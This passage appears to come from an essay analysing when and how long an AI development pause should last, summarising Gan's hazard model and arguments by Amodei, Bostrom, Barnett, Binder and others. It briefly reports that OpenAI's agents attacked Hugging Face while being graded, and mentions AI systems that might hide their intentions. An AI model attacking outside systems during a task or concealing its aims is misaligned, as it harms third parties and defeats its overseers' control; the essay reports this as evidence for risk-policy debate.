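$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best model and $\dot F$ is how fast it rises. The term $h$ is the danger of running a model that capable, and it builds up with every month of use. The term $k$ is the danger of moving to a stronger model that nobody understands yet. This second danger depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both dangers.

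If safety research achieves nothing, a slower lab takes the same dangerous steps and spends longer running dangerous AI models. Under that assumption, the model estimates that a year's delay raises the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points if it comes from the AI Futures Project's fixed compute shares, and by 17 if it comes from the project's rule that researchers use older AI models.

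An early pause would still lower the risk by almost 5 points, because chips pile up during the pause and the lab then gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. Gan assumes that a fast step is no more dangerous than a slow one, whereas people who worry about overhang believe it is more dangerous.

### Which numbers are guesses

| Origin | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Judgements by the AI Futures Project | 18 months at full speed; a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% under strict safety rules; a year before a rival catches up |
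| Gan's assumptions | Computing power doubles every six months; safety research normally gets 5% of it; running models and advancing to stronger ones are equally dangerous at full speed; three-quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability range |
| Fitted to the judgements | Each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger |

Gan got the 8.3 per cent by treating the strict safety rules as a 12-month pause and calculating how productive research would have to be to bring the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The model therefore isn't evidence that safety research works, because its monthly rate comes from one group's guess about a year of caution. Gan says that nobody has measured the real rate, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give a median risk of only 5 to 10 per cent.

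### What a one-year pause achieves

In Gan's main scenario, the lab stops capability research for 12 months and gives the freed computing power to safety research. Safety research then has 11 times its usual computing power but advances only 2.2 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. If development then resumes its original course a year late, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. The same proportional cut would reduce a starting risk of 10 per cent to 2 per cent.

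A lab that resumes at full effort, with more chips than it had before, makes up some of the lost time, so the pause lowers the risk by 55 percentage points instead of 60. From that case, Gan also changed the conditions one at a time, keeping the risk at full speed at 75 per cent and starting each pause on its best date.

| Change | Fall in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 55 points |
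| A fifth of safety computing also makes AI more capable | 49 points |
| Only half of safety knowledge carries over from the first models to the last | 42 points |
| Safety research is half as productive | 35 points |
| Safety research is a quarter as productive | 21 points |
| The freed computing power serves customers instead | 12 points |

The last row shows the AI Futures Project's own version of a temporary pause. This version is easier to enforce because inspectors don't have to distinguish safety research from capability research, but in this model it loses more than three-quarters of the benefit.

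### Whether to pause early or wait

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted because the models were too weak to seriously deceive people or carry out significant cyberattacks. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In Gan's terms, Amodei thinks safety research has gone from nearly useless to productive.

The trouble with this argument is that someone could repeat it every year. If researchers learn more from each generation of models than from the last, they might do better to delay a pause until the next one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) takes this reasoning furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He expects moderate progress on safety until researchers have the system that really matters, then very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slower progress after that. In many of his scenarios,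 the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years once they have that system. In some, it is best to hurry until they have it.

Bostrom's plan works only if researchers can safely study the finished system before anyone deploys it, but in Gan's model, a system is dangerous as soon as a lab runs it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while a program was still grading their work, so at least some of the danger comes before release.

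Gan tested the choice of date directly, using the 12-month pause after which development follows its original course.

| Assumption about safety research | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout, all knowledge carries over | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Productivity triples by the end, all knowledge carries over | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
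| Equally productive throughout, half carries over | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Productivity triples by the end, half carries over | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

When only half the knowledge carries over, the best time to start the pause is only two months later, and waiting until then gains 0.03 points. A long wait helps only if later models also make research much more productive, and even then it gains about 3 points. The loss of knowledge takes away about 16 points if research stays equally productive. How well safety methods carry over to stronger models therefore matters far more than exactly when the pause starts.

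The best start date is also very hard to find, because it depends on how long the whole period lasts, and nobody will know that in advance. If the period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best start in the last case moves from month 9 to month 26, and waiting for it gains 6 points. Forecasts that Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months but give a one-in-ten chance of at least several years. Waiting too long is risky because three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. In the main version, a short pause that starts after month 16.7 increases the risk.

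This is a good argument for starting a pause early once AI can automate software engineering. It doesn't show whether to pause before then, because the model doesn't cover that period. Amodei wants to slow down already because AI has begun to speed up its own development. But Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early and people decide it was pointless, they may refuse a later one that would have helped.

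### When a year is not enough

A pause can greatly reduce the total risk and still break a limit on monthly risk. Gan's limit is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, a little looser than the AI Futures Project's example of 1 per cent a month. This gives a combined hazard of 0.049 a month. He chose the limit so that a lab that slowed just enough to meet it would finish exactly a year late.

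The pause that cuts the total risk to 15 per cent fails this test. At full speed, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month by the end. Twelve months of concentrated safety research lower it to about 0.13 a month, which is still more than twice the ceiling. To get under the ceiling, the lab would have to pause for 17.2 months, but a rival could overtake it after 12.

If productivity triples and only half the knowledge carries over, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, and no later starting date works either. Even with a ceiling of 0.15, about three times as high, a 12-month pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, because researchers would learn too little that carries over if it started sooner, and the lab would already have exceeded the ceiling if it started later.

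Gan finds a plan that satisfies both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay. The lab spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develops new models at the original pace. By then its computing power has grown so much that this development needs only an eighth of it, and the rest goes to safety research. The plan works if the productivity of safety research is at least 69 per cent of the fitted rate. Below 57 per cent, no plan works, and between the two figures Gan can't say whether any does.

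### What people lose by waiting

Under that plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all the value that AI services would have provided in the first two years, and 13 per cent of the value over five years. If a regulator could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as the fitted rate, the lab could stop for 7.5 months and keep serving customers afterwards, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value.

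Delaying medical advances could do far more harm. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, and hopes that superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. A year's delay would cause fewer deaths than that, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach patients. But even if AI would otherwise have ended all deaths at once, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, each point saves 80 million lives on average. A productive pause could easily lower the risk that much, but a pause without safety research might not.

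### How a pause could become permanent

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, worries more about pauses that never end. (He is not the Barnett who studied how much compute new methods need.) He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten extra years with no fixed end date. Governments could ban it outright, regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it, or keep extending a temporary pause. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced in 2011 after the Fukushima accident, became part of a complete phase-out.

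Barnett expects extensions by default because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, particularly if it might hide its intentions. People could also support an extension because they fear losing their jobs. This objection applies most strongly to an agreement like Plan S, which lets development resume only when it no longer poses catastrophic risks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, or a pause with a scheduled end like the one in Plan A, gives officials less discretion to prolong the delay, though the German case shows that they can still extend a deadline.

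Like a fixed limit on training runs, a long pause would get harder to enforce every year. Barnett cites an estimate that human-level AI might eventually take only about $10^{24}$ calculations to train, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even if a global ban on hardware made computing 11 times as expensive, the price could return to its original level within a decade. Image recognition researchers have also halved the computing they need about every nine months. If AI in general improved at that rate, the two trends together would cancel the price increase in about two years. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state that monitored research and restricted what scientists could publish.

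One reader replied that countries would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. If the reader is right, a very long pause threatens freedom less but is also less likely to last. Neither outcome counts against a pause of a year or two, and Barnett says he is uncertain about the merits of a brief pause.

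He also accepts that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he saw little firm evidence from real systems that one was coming. The Hugging Face attack has since provided some evidence of dangerous behaviour, though not of a threat to humanity.

### Economists' models of how long to wait

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching advanced AI against the other dangers people face while they wait. Let $r$ be the risk of launching and $m$ the yearly risk from everything else. Waiting pays as long as

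$$\frac{-\dot r}{1-r} > m,$$

which means that the chance of a safe launch must grow faster, in proportion, than other dangers reduce the chance of surviving until then. Suppose that launching now carries a 10 per cent risk, that safety work cuts this risk by a tenth each year, and that other threats to humanity add up to 0.2 per cent a year. The best choice is to wait about 16 years, until the risk is down to 2 per cent.

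The answer changes if $m$ is the risk of any one person dying. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly a 2.5 per cent risk of death a year. By the same rule, they should launch as soon as the risk from launching is below about 19 per cent, so they would accept 10 per cent immediately. His simplest comparison is between launching now and never launching. It assumes that successful AI extends life expectancy to 1,400 years, so launching increases life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent. He also presents more realistic models and says that none of the models is a policy recommendation by itself.

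Charles Jones's 2024 model, as Bostrom summarises it, calculates how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The result depends mainly on how quickly extra income loses its value to people who are already rich. If it loses value quickly, growth justifies little risk, but the acceptable risk is much higher if AI also lengthens lives. Barnett cites Jones as evidence that delay is harmful, but waiting doesn't make the AI safer in this model because the yearly risk is fixed. The model therefore can't show whether a pause spent on safety research would do more good than harm.

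Gan says that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study how to adopt a new technology while society is still learning about its harms. Such learning is a reason to go slowly if the early harms are small enough to recover from, but it is much less useful if the first clear warning is a catastrophe.

Bostrom's conclusions also depend on whose interests he counts. His recent paper considers only people alive today. As Barnett recounts, Bostrom concluded two decades earlier that a delay of more than 10 million years might be justified if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point, because so many people could live in the future. Barnett rejects that argument too, because it treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation that waited so long would be as valuable as one we might build soon.

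In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom's recent paper for leaving out future generations and for assuming that people want longer lives at almost any risk. He doubts that many would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.
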